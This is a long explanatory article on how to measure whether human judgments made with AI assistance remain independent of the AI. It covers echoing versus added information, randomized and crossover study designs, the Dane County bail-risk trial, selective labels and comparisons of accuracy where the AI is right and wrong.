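# Measuring whether AI-assisted human judgments remain independent of the AI

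## What it means for a human judgment to be independent of an AI

People who label data, read medical scans, moderate online content or check the work of AI systems often see an AI's answer before they give their own. In data labelling, this is called pre-annotation. An AI proposes labels for thousands of documents, and human annotators review and correct them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of this workflow in fields from autonomous driving to misinformation detection. People who rely on the result tend to count the human judgment as a second opinion, but sometimes the person has only repeated the AI's answer.

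Suppose a reviewer goes through 1,000 labels from an AI and approves 970 of them. The labels may be very good, or the reviewer may be copying, and the approval rate of 97% cannot settle which. Three sets of invented figures all produce it:

| Labels and reviewer | Correct labels approved | Wrong labels approved | Total approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very good labels, careful reviewer | 970 of 970 | 0 of 30 | 970 |
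| Poor labels, copying reviewer | 776 of 800 | 194 of 200 | 970 |
| Fair labels, reviewer who checks some | 891 of 900 | 79 of 100 | 970 |

The difference lies in what happened to the wrong labels, and in ordinary work nobody knows which labels are wrong. The evidence needed to distinguish a person who adds information from one who echoes the AI depends partly on what "independent" means. The word has at least three meanings here that are easy to confuse.

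### Three senses of independence

Some notation helps.

- Y is the correct answer on an item. Somebody has to establish it by some procedure, the reference standard, and that procedure can itself go wrong.
- A is the AI's output on the item: an answer, a label, a score or a recommendation.
- H0 is the unassisted verdict, which a person gives without seeing A.
- H1 is the assisted verdict, which a person gives after or while seeing A.

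A plain H stands for either verdict.

H and A are statistically independent if, once Y is known, neither helps to predict the other, so that P(H | A, Y) = P(H | Y). Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) use an example of two jurors in *Independent Opinions?* to explain why the condition on Y is essential. If one competent juror thinks the defendant guilty, that raises the probability that the defendant is guilty, which raises the probability that a second competent juror thinks so. Their opinions correlate although neither has influenced the other, because the facts of the case are a common cause of both. Holding the facts fixed removes that source of correlation, so any correlation that remains must have another source.

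A person's verdict is causally independent of the AI if it would have been the same had the AI given a different output. H0 has this property almost by construction. H1 may or may not have it, and a single verdict cannot show which, because the person saw only one A on that item.

Informational independence, or added information, means that H contains information about Y that A does not, so P(Y | A, H) differs from P(Y | A). The name "independence" is awkward because the condition requires the person's verdict and the truth to remain dependent once A is known. Still, this sense of independence matters most to anyone deciding whether a human check is worth paying for, and statisticians can test for it formally when Y is known for enough items.

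### How the three come apart

Suppose two doctors who have never met learned the same wrong cut-off for a blood test from the same textbook. They will misdiagnose the same patients, so their verdicts are causally independent but statistically dependent. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of sunny weather that makes every juror more lenient. Even among defendants who are in fact innocent, one juror's "innocent" verdict then predicts another's. Their general remedy is to hold fixed all the common causes of the opinions, rather than only the truth. This restores independence as long as the opinions do not affect one another, but an evaluator can rarely list every cause that two judges share.

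In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers how a layperson should weigh several experts who agree. John Pollock had suggested to him that, without evidence to the contrary, we may presume that one expert's opinion has no bearing on the probability of another's once the truth is fixed. Goldman disagreed, arguing that people who work in the same field very commonly take their views from some third expert or group, even when neither has influenced the other. A person and a language model can also share sources in this way. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) notes that a model trained on medical text by human authors may also have absorbed the rules of thumb that mislead clinicians.

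A judgment can be independent of the AI and still be worthless. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin is causally and statistically independent of the AI, but the verdicts give no information about Y.

The reverse case, in which the AI moves the person and the person still adds information, matters more in practice because assistance is supposed to produce it. Goldman describes a case like this between two human experts. One listens to the other's reasons, thinks of objections the other never considered, finds that they fail, and agrees. The listener's belief depends partly on the other expert's, but the listener would not have agreed if one of the objections had held, so the agreement still adds information.

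*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports cases that look like this among people answering questions with AI suggestions. Some questions required reading a long text, where people easily miss the key passage. The suggestion pointed them to the relevant part, which they could check themselves. In datasets about deceptive behaviour, people often caught malicious intentions that the AI had missed. The same analysis found that suggestions failed when checking them took more effort than answering the question had, or when they introduced a distraction that overrode careful reasoning. The analysis was a qualitative reading of selected items, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weaker evidence of how common it is.

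### Echoing

Goldman also worked out when a second opinion is worth nothing. He begins with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower may be exactly as reliable as the guru, and must be if their beliefs always coincide, yet hearing from the follower gives no further reason to accept the guru's view. For a reviewer and an AI label, the calculation runs:

odds that the label is right, given approval = odds before approval × P(approve | label right) / P(approve | label wrong)

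A reviewer who approves everything has a ratio of 1 over 1, so their approval leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true if Goldman's follower adopts the leader's opinion only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the rate is the same when the leader is right as when the leader is wrong. The two terms then cancel, and the agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Below, "echoing" means adopting an AI's answer about equally often whether it is right or wrong.

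The copying reviewer in the table approves 97% of correct labels and 97% of wrong ones, so neither the approvals nor the 30 rejections are evidence of whether a label is right. Before review, a label has a 90% chance of being right. Approval by the reviewer who checks some labels raises this to only about 92%, because that reviewer approves 79 of the 100 wrong labels, but a rejection lowers it to 30%. By any ordinary standard this reviewer relies far too much on the AI, yet the few rejections are quite informative. Echoing the AI and adding signal are matters of degree, and the same person can echo more when approving and add more signal when rejecting.

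For Goldman, a second opinion is useful only if the second believer is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Given some competence, full statistical independence would meet this condition, but partial independence is enough.

### Why agreement shows none of the three

How often the person and the AI agree is easy to measure, even without knowing Y, but the agreement rate doesn't separate the different reasons they might agree.

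Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions without communicating, and their errors are independent. If each is right 60% of the time, they agree on 52% of items (both are right on 36% and both are wrong on 16%). If each is right 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5%. The second pair agree more because they are more accurate, not because either judge copied the other. If one judge in the first pair copied the other, they would agree on every item but be no more accurate.

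High agreement can therefore occur whether the human judgment is causally independent of the AI or entirely dependent on it. It does not establish statistical dependence either, because that means an association that remains once Y is fixed, and the raw rate pools the items where Y is yes with those where it is no. Nor does agreement measure added information, since the three reviewers in the table have identical agreement rates but their verdicts add very different amounts. Low agreement is no more reassuring, as the coin-tosser shows. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement among several people may also overstate the quality of the data when all of them saw the same AI labels.

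### Anchoring, automation bias and complementarity

Research on assisted judgment uses a few further terms that overlap with the three senses without matching any of them.

Anchoring is the pull toward a value seen first, beyond what that value justifies as evidence. Someone who is right 70% of the time should move toward the answer of an AI that is right 90% of the time after learning it, so the movement is not in itself a sign of bias. To establish anchoring, one must show that the person's judgment was not causally independent of the AI and also that the AI's influence was too strong. The excess influence is harder to demonstrate.

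Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking, seems to depend on what the person sees. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools that help people judge whether an AI's answer is true. A tool that only retrieved relevant passages had generally positive effects. When the supporting material came from a language model that also recommended a decision, people relied on it inappropriately and missed errors, although they reported no more trust in that material than in the other kinds. Similarly, in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts with an AI assistant tended to over-rely on it when they saw its overall judgment together with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. People who saw only the evidence did no differently from unassisted raters on the items that the model got wrong.

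Complementarity means that a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Human judgments can add information without producing it. Suppose 900 of an AI's 1,000 binary labels are correct, and a reviewer rejects 30 of those and 21 of the 100 wrong ones. The rejections carry information, because a rejected label has about a 59% chance of being correct, compared with 90% for labels overall. But most of the rejected labels are still correct, so reversing them all lowers the number of correct labels from 900 to 891. A study can therefore find no complementarity even when the human judgments carry information.

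### Checkers who saw the first answer

Survey researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. In a census, people describe their work in words, and clerks called coders assign each description a number for an occupation or industry. Coders make mistakes, so statistical offices have their work checked. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, distinguishes two ways to organise the check. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first coder's code and decides whether it is correct. In independent verification, one or more further coders code the same answer without seeing anyone else's code, and a rule, usually a majority vote, picks the final code. Dependent verification produces an H1 and independent verification an H0, with a human coder in place of the AI.

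Dependent verifiers leave many errors uncorrected. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was 50%, and a 1967 study of the 1965 census gave that figure some support. Three especially skilled coders, each working alone, recoded a sample of already verified forms. The researchers took the majority code as correct and compared it with the code before and after the original check. For a person's relationship to the head of the household, an easy item, the first coders had made 19 errors in 1,147 cases in one subsample, and the check reduced them to 9, a drop of 53%. For industry, a three-digit code that is much easier to confuse, the check reduced 80 errors in 548 cases to 53, a drop of 34%.

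Lyberg thinks these figures probably make dependent verification look somewhat worse than it was, because the comparison charged coders with errors even when the majority code was debatable. But later work also suggests that dependent verification misses many errors. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) summarises experiments in which control coders missed at least half of the errors. People who checked a list of housing units against the street added only 81% of the missing units.

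Beck and colleagues applied the framework to AI labels. They asked 2,784 participants to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and they planted errors in the figures. Participants caught 82% of the wrong-digit errors and 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. These percentages are not comparable with those for the Swedish clerks, who did a different task, but in both cases the check was weakest on the difficult material, a pattern that a single catch rate for a reviewer can obscure.

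Independent verification costs more and takes longer, and the majority can still be wrong. Lyberg repeats an example from the coding of causes of death. One instruction assigns code 111 to a certain diagnosis, and a later one changes the code to 123 if a second diagnosis is present. Two coders who stop reading after the first instruction will outvote a third who reads both, and the third will be charged with an error. In one series of tests in which no coder saw another's answer, an expert found the majority code wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases.

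### Programs that failed together

Software engineers tested that weakness on a large scale. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that versions written separately will fail independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, all three should fail together on about one in a billion.

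Knight and Leveson (1986) directly tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of an extensively tested reference program.

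Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times in the million, but this happened 1,255 times. The test statistic was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

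Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program and one Irvine program did so 325 times. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the idiosyncratic mistakes and leave the common ones.

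Knight and Leveson tested one application, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than predicted by assuming the programs fail independently, not that it never works. Some of its proponents still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what they had done in it.

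Amoei and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to clinicians and a language model. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, clinicians working alone err on 9.5% and the model errs on 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases. Instead, both are wrong on 1.5% (called double faults), about 2.1 times the expected number. None of that excess can come from copying, because the clinicians record their diagnoses before the model's output appears. If the clinicians had already seen the model's answers, a hospital could not tell from the same count how much of the excess came from deference and how much from hard cases. Amoei and colleagues would therefore run the audit again with the clinicians using the model.

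## Randomizing evaluators between assisted and unassisted work

The second audit that Amoei and colleagues propose would give a hospital its clinicians' error rates with and without the model. Whether the model explains the difference depends on how each clinician and case ended up in one condition or the other.

### What random assignment buys

Nobody can observe both a fresh H0 and a fresh H1 from the same person on the same item, because the person has already seen the item by the second verdict. The AI's output does not have this problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that a lender can run an AI on applications that loan officers decided long ago. But the lender cannot find out what an officer who had the AI's help would have decided without it. A study therefore has to compare averages over many verdicts.

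Comparing existing assisted and unassisted work can be badly misleading. Suppose reviewers use an AI only on hard cases, where it raises their accuracy from 60% to 70%, and work alone on easy cases, where they are right 90% of the time. The records then show 70% accuracy with the AI and 90% without it, even though the AI helped. Randomly assigning the AI to reviewers or cases makes the two groups alike on average in difficulty and everything else, including things nobody recorded. Any difference in the verdicts beyond chance then comes from the assistance.

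Comparisons over time are not a safe substitute for randomization. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that scores the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. Its supporting information lists four earlier before-and-after studies of the PSA, with conflicting findings. Two found that the share of people released without bail rose by 20 and 11 percentage points, with no matching change in missed court dates. Another found that missed dates fell from 30% to 24% and new crimes from 20% to 15%. The last found a temporary increase in releases and a longer-term rise in missed dates. Several of these courts had adopted the PSA as part of a larger package of reforms, so the studies could not isolate its effect.

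Randomization also does not separate the effects of interventions that are given together. An early trial in New York combined a simple risk tool with phone reminders, and the share of defendants released without bail rose from 14% to 60%. Similarly, a trial that gives one group both an AI and more time per case measures their combined effect.

Random assignment also measures only an average effect. If assistance corrects ten wrong verdicts and makes ten correct ones wrong, average accuracy stays the same even though the AI changed twenty verdicts. Randomizing whether people see the AI's answer shows the effect of seeing that answer, but to learn whether people would follow a different one, the experimenter has to randomize what the AI says.

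### Splitting the evaluators

The simplest design assigns each evaluator to work with the AI or without it for the whole study. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of how much better or worse the average evaluator does with assistance on the kind of case studied. This estimate relies on the groups not exchanging answers and on people staying in their assigned group.

The supporting information reanalyses an experiment of this kind by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton. Crowd workers read short profiles of criminal offenders and predicted whether each would be arrested again within three years. One group saw an algorithm's prediction with the profile, and the other first answered from the profile alone. On the same 1,022 offenders, workers' answers matched the algorithm's in 61.9% of cases when they had not seen its prediction and 64.3% when they had. Most of the agreement in the assisted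 group would therefore have occurred anyway. The original study concluded that workers did not anchor on the algorithm.

The weakness of this design is that differences in skill between people can hide the effect of assistance. Suppose individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and each group has 20 people. The difference between the group averages then has a standard error of about 3.2 points, even if every person judges an unlimited number of cases. A study of this size would often miss a real effect of 5 points. Testing everyone unassisted beforehand and pairing people of similar skill reduces the problem.

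Unlike the other designs, this one can run for months and detect slow changes, such as growing trust in the AI or a loss of skill among its users, because one group never sees the AI.

### Splitting the cases

An experimenter can instead let the same evaluator see the AI's output on a random half of the cases. Each evaluator then contributes equally to both conditions, so stable differences between evaluators, such as skill, cancel out. The comparison estimates how showing the output on a case affects these evaluators' judgments. The design also suits workplaces where the law requires a person to make every decision, since the AI never decides anything.

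Randomly assigning each evaluator's cases to assisted or unassisted work assumes that the cases do not affect one another. This assumption fails if evaluators learn from the AI. An evaluator who has seen a few hundred AI labels may begin to anticipate them, so that their unassisted verdicts also move towards the AI's. The measured difference between the conditions then shrinks, and the evaluator looks more independent than they are. Effort can also shift between conditions. An evaluator who hurries through the assisted cases may have more time for the unassisted ones, which would make assistance look worse than it would be if every case were assisted.

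### Crossing over, with a washout

In a crossover study, every evaluator works one session with the AI and one without it. Half of them start with the AI and half without it. If they judge the same cases twice, a washout period of some weeks separates the sessions so that they forget the cases. Researchers can then compare each evaluator's assisted and unassisted verdicts on the same case, which removes differences between evaluators and between cases.

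The random order takes care of ordinary practice and fatigue but not of everything that carries over. Let τ be the effect of assistance on accuracy and π the change between sessions that would have happened anyway. Let λ be whatever an assisted session adds to the unassisted session after it, for example because the evaluator learned something from the AI. Subtracting unassisted from assisted accuracy gives:

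- AI first: τ − π − λ
- AI second: τ + π
- average of the two: τ − λ/2

The term π cancels, but half of λ remains. If assistance adds 10 points, practice adds 3 and the carried-over lesson adds 4, the two groups show gains of 3 and 13 points, and the study's estimate is their average, 8 points. A longer washout helps people forget particular cases, but it may do little about a habit or rule of thumb they picked up from the AI. Using only the first session avoids the problem, but leaves a noisier comparison between two groups of people.

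### Every reader, every case

Radiology's standard design is the multi-reader multi-case study, in which every reader judges every case. Readers often judge the cases both with and without assistance, with a washout period in between, which makes the study a crossover as well. The design estimates the average effect over a population of readers and a population of cases. It requires many readings, such as 8,000 for 20 readers who each read 200 cases twice. It also assumes that people read test cases as they would read real ones, which is doubtful when experimenters have added extra diseased cases to get enough positives and when no patient depends on the answer.

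The number of readings makes such studies look more precise than they are. Write the effect of assistance on reader j's accuracy for case k as an overall effect, plus a part that belongs to the reader, a part that belongs to the case, and a remainder. With J readers and K cases, the variance of the average effect is

σ²(reader) / J + σ²(case) / K + σ²(remainder) / (J × K)

Only the last term shrinks with the total number of readings. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points for readers, 30 for cases and 50 for the remainder. With 42 readers and 40 cases, the standard error is 5.1 points. An analyst who treated the 1,680 differences as unrelated would calculate 1.4 points, and would probably report some effects that do not exist. Doubling the readers to 84 lowers the correct standard error only to 4.9 points, while doubling the cases to 80 lowers it to 3.8.

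An analysis that treats both readers and cases as random includes all three terms. If an analyst leaves out the reader term, the conclusions apply only to the readers in the study, and the same is true of the case term and the cases. The case term probably matters more in studies of AI assistance than in most others, because every reader sees the same AI output. When the AI is wrong about a case, it can mislead all 42 readers at once, so their errors are closer to one piece of evidence than to 42.

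### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues' trial split the cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The PSA computes its risk scores from the arrestee's age and criminal history, and a further formula turns them into a recommendation of one or the other. The experimenters gave the judge this recommendation in a random selection of cases. The analysis uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The 2024 preprint of the paper gives the counts from which the following figures come:

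| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Signature bond where the PSA recommended it | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) |
| Cash bail overall | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Agreement was 5.6 points higher when the judge saw the recommendation (standard error 2.0 points), which is good evidence that the decisions were not causally independent of it. But the hidden arm suggests that the judge would have agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases without seeing it, so most of the 75.5% agreement was not due to its influence. The overall rate of cash bail hardly changed. Someone who compared only bail rates would have concluded that the PSA had no influence, even though it affected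 which people had to pay.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would commit a new crime on a signature bond, or grants a signature bond to someone who would not. A false negative is a person released on a signature bond who is then arrested again, and a false positive is a person who had to post cash bail unnecessarily. The definition leaves out what happens under cash bail, so it doesn't account for whether bail would have prevented the crime.

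### Selective labels

The court can count its false negatives but not its false positives, because once the judge demands bail, nobody can observe what that person would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions under study determine which cases have a known answer. D'Amour encountered the problem when advising a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records for the applicants its loan officers had approved, but not for those they had turned down.

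Neither error rate in the trial can therefore be computed, with the recommendation or without it. The difference between the two can, and random assignment is what makes this possible. Everyone who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond is either a true negative (the judge released them) or a false positive (the judge demanded bail). Randomization makes the share of such people the same in both arms, apart from chance. Each additional true negative in one arm must then mean one fewer false positive there, so

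change in errors = change in false negatives − change in true negatives

and the court can count both terms on the right.

Take two invented arms of 1,000 cases each. Without the AI, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 140 are arrested again and 610 are not. With the AI, the judge also releases 750, of whom 130 are arrested again and 620 are not. False negatives have fallen by 10 and true negatives have risen by 10, so there are 20 fewer errors. The total number of errors depends on how many of the 1,000 would have stayed out of trouble, which nobody knows, but the difference does not:

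| People who would stay out of trouble | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 700 | 230 | 210 | −20 |
| 750 | 280 | 260 | −20 |
| 800 | 330 | 310 | −20 |

The argument requires two further assumptions. The first is that the recommendation affects the arrestee only through the judge's decision. If the judge told an arrestee about the score and the arrestee behaved differently as a result, the two arms would no longer contain the same mix of people. The experimenters therefore relied on arrestees not knowing whether the judge had received a recommendation. The second assumption is that a recommendation in one case does not affect the decision in another. Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted the analysis to first arrests to make this assumption more credible. The restriction excludes repeat appearances by the same person, but a judge could still learn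 over time how the PSA tends to score people.

### What the trial could have detected

Seeing the recommendation produced no statistically significant change in the judge's error rate, either overall or in separate analyses of men, women, white arrestees and non-white arrestees. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise, which seems generous. According to their supporting information, the standard error of the difference in error rates is 3.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points in each direction. By their power calculation, a trial of 2,000 cases has only a 30% chance of detecting a 5-point change. By the same formula, an 80% chance would require roughly 7,700 cases.

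Suppose the rise in agreement occurred because the recommendation only ever moved the judge towards the PSA's answer, and that each move corrected a wrong decision. The error rate would then have fallen by 5.6 points, and a trial of this size would have had about a one-in-three chance of detecting this. So although the trial can show that the PSA influenced the judge, it cannot show that the influence was useless. A change in agreement is easier to detect here than a change in accuracy, because outcomes are known for only some of the cases and the accuracy calculation has to combine two noisy counts.

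The standard errors also concern new cases from the same court. They do not tell how other judges would respond to the same recommendations.

### When the unassisted arm is not unassisted

All these designs rely on people in the unassisted condition working without AI. Someone who judges cases at home on their own computer can easily paste them into a chatbot. Suppose people agree with the AI on 70% of items when they work alone and on 85% when they see its answers. If 30% of the unassisted group secretly consult the same AI, that group's agreement rises to 74.5%. The apparent influence of the AI then falls from 15 points to 10.5, which makes people look more independent of the AI than they are.

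When some evaluators use AI against instructions, keeping everyone in their randomly assigned group is better than removing those who admit to it. Those who cheat are unlikely to be a random sample, and nobody can identify the people in the assisted group who would have cheated if assigned to the other one. The effect of AI can then be estimated by dividing the observed difference between the groups by the difference in the share who used AI, which here is 10.5 / 0.7, or 15 points. This estimate describes people who follow their instructions, and it depends on an accurate measure of how many did not. Supervised rooms and computers without internet access are more reliable than a questionnaire, although they make the task less like evaluators' ordinary work.

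Habits from earlier AI use are harder to keep out of the unassisted condition. A radiologist who has read scans with an AI for two years may have come to judge them in ways that match its output, or may have stopped practising the part of the task that it does well. Taking the AI away for an afternoon would not undo either change. The trial then estimates the effect of withdrawing an AI from people used to it, which can differ a good deal from the effect of introducing one. To measure the effect of introducing an AI, a hospital has to record unassisted verdicts before it arrives, or introduce it in randomly chosen departments first.

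Some people may refuse to work without AI. If they decline before the assignment, the comparison remains fair, but it no longer covers those who depend on the AI most. Refusals after the assignment are worse because they can bias the comparison. Suppose 80% of evaluators are right on 80% of cases when alone, the other 20% are right on only 60%, and with AI everyone is right on 82%. The true gain is 6 points, from 76% to 82%. If the less accurate 20% quit when told to work alone, the unassisted average becomes 80% and the gain appears to be 2 points. A study should therefore report how many people left each arm and how far the result could change under different assumptions about their missing verdicts.

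### The same cases twice in one day

Many studies avoid recruiting a separate group by having everyone judge the cases alone and then again with the AI. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, did this with 42 orthopedic physicians in China, 27 of intermediate rank and 15 senior. The physicians read 40 short case descriptions, each of a different rare disease, and gave one diagnosis per case. Later the same day they diagnosed the same cases again, when they could also see a language model's main diagnosis and five alternatives. Mean accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among the intermediate physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among the senior ones.

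The gains are so large that the model very probably caused most of them. The design does not isolate the model's effect, however, because by the second round the physicians had already thought about every case once and could reconsider their answers. Li and colleagues forbade them to consult textbooks or websites between the rounds, which rules out outside reading as an explanation, but memory could still distort the result in either direction. A second look may bring a forgotten disease to mind, while a physician who remembers the first answer may be reluctant to abandon it. Li and colleagues warn of recall bias and call for randomized and crossover studies with a washout period.

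A control group would have helped even without a washout. If half the physicians had gone through the cases a second time without the model, their improvement would have measured the value of a second look, and subtracting it from the other half's improvement would have given the effect of the model. Recording a first verdict before the AI appears, as one group also did in the experiments of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, shows who changed their mind, but on its own it does not show how many would have done so without the AI.

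### The AI alone

Comparing assisted with unassisted people doesn't show how well the AI would do alone. In Li and colleagues' study, the model that the physicians consulted was right on 36 of the 40 cases, as were two of the other three language models tested. A physician who copied its main diagnosis every time would have scored 90%. Both groups of physicians improved greatly with its help but still scored lower than that. Without the model's own score, readers could easily have concluded that physicians and the model were an excellent combination.

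This seems to be a common pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. A study without an AI-only arm cannot detect complementarity, where the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

The third arm is usually easy to run, because an experimenter can give the AI every case and compare its answers with the reference standard without recruiting or randomizing anyone. Selective labels complicate the comparison. In the hidden arm of the Dane County trial, the judge demanded bail in 89 cases, or 9.4%, where the PSA recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. If all of them would have committed new crimes, the PSA was wrong and the judge right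 in all 89 cases, and if none would have, the reverse is true. Using this arm alone, the difference between the PSA's error rate and the judge's could lie anywhere in a range 18.9 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to narrow such a range by combining the outcomes from both arms.

Even so, they found that following the PSA automatically would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions did. The data clearly favour the judge overall only if an unnecessary demand for bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a new crime. But once unnecessary bail counts roughly twice as much, simply never demanding cash bail does better than the judge.

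The same method can evaluate an AI that no judge in the trial saw. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open-source language model, twelve facts about each arrestee and asked it to choose between release and bail. Llama 3 would also have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge.

An AI-only arm also shows how many cases the AI got wrong, which are the cases where a study can observe people resisting a wrong answer. In the orthopedic study, the model's main diagnosis was wrong on only four cases. The 42 physicians gave 168 assisted diagnoses on those cases, but even a clear result could reflect the peculiarities of four diseases.

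## Comparing agreement with the AI against agreement with the truth

In the orthopedic study, only the four cases that the model got wrong could distinguish a physician who copied it from one who already knew the diagnosis. To separate agreement with the AI from agreement with the truth, an analyst has to sort the items by whether the AI was right and whether people judged them correctly without it.

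### The four-cell table

Suppose an AI and a group of unassisted people answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no items, and the correct answers are known (they were not in the Dane County trial). The counts are invented:

| | People right | People wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 580 | 220 | 800 |
| AI wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Out of 1,000 items, the people are right on 700 and the AI on 800. They agree on 660 items, where both are right or both are wrong, and disagree on the other 340.

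Suppose two groups of such people now see the AI's answers and keep any answer the AI shares, so that only the 340 disagreements can change. Group E (for echo) adopts the AI's answer in 90% of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong. Group S (for signal) adopts it in 75% of disagreements when it is right and 25% when it is wrong. Group E ends up with 790 correct answers: 580 that it shared with the AI from the start, 198 that it took from the AI (90% of 220) and 12 that it kept when the AI was wrong (10% of 120). Group S ends up with 835: the same 580, 165 that it took from the AI (75% of 220) and 90 that it kept when the AI was wrong (75% of 120).

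| | Unassisted | Group E | Group S | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the truth | 70.0% | 79.0% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Agreement with the AI | 66.0% | 96.6% | 85.5% | – |
| Correct where the AI is right | 580 of 800 | 778 of 800 | 745 of 800 | 800 of 800 |
| Correct where the AI is wrong | 120 of 200 | 12 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The assumption about shared answers is roughly realistic. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, a 2020 survey on melanoma images, contains a real table of this kind. On average, the dermatologist and the AI were both right on 55% of cases, only the AI on 27%, only the dermatologist on 10% and neither on 8%. After seeing the AI's answer, the dermatologists changed their own 1% of the time when both had been wrong and 46% of the time when only the AI had been right.

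### Why beating unassisted people proves little

Groups E and S are both much more accurate than unassisted people, so comparing only these accuracies would make assistance look successful in both groups. But Group E catches 12 of the AI's 200 errors, whereas people working alone would have avoided 120 of them.

A little algebra shows why. Let r be the share of disagreements in which people adopt the AI's answer when it is right, and w the same share when it is wrong. The number of correct answers is

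580 + 220r + 120(1 − w) = 700 + 220r − 120w

For a person who echoes, r and w are equal, and this becomes 700 + 100r. Their accuracy rises steadily from 70% if they ignore the AI to 80% if they always copy it. So better accuracy than unassisted work doesn't show independence, because anyone who echoes an AI more accurate than themselves will be more accurate than unassisted people, however little thought they give to the items.

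Scoring higher than the AI does on its own is much stronger evidence. Under the same assumption, nobody in this example can do so unless r is larger than w, meaning they can partly tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Group S rejects the AI's answer on 145 items and is right on 90 of them. Group E rejects it on 34 and is right on only 12, so the group would have scored higher by always accepting the AI's answer.

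Suppose a third group, when it disagrees with the AI, adopts 70% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. It gets 794 items right, six fewer than the AI alone and four more than Group E, but it catches 60 of the AI's errors, compared with Group E's 12. Overall accuracy cannot distinguish these groups, even when a study includes an AI-only arm. Studies need to report accuracy separately for items the AI gets right and items it gets wrong, along with the accuracy of unassisted people on the same items.

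The average results of the 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* fit several explanations. According to the summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an essay on the language people use about AI, assisted people outperformed unassisted people in 85% of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Both results would occur if people merely echoed AIs that outperformed them, or if people caught many of the AI's errors but rejected even more of its good advice.

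A small average effect is just as hard to interpret. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists each made 24 classifications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Their accuracy rose by 3% where the advice was correct and fell by 7% where it was wrong. The average rise of about 1% could therefore be mistaken for a sign that they hardly used the advice.

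### Over-reliance and under-reliance

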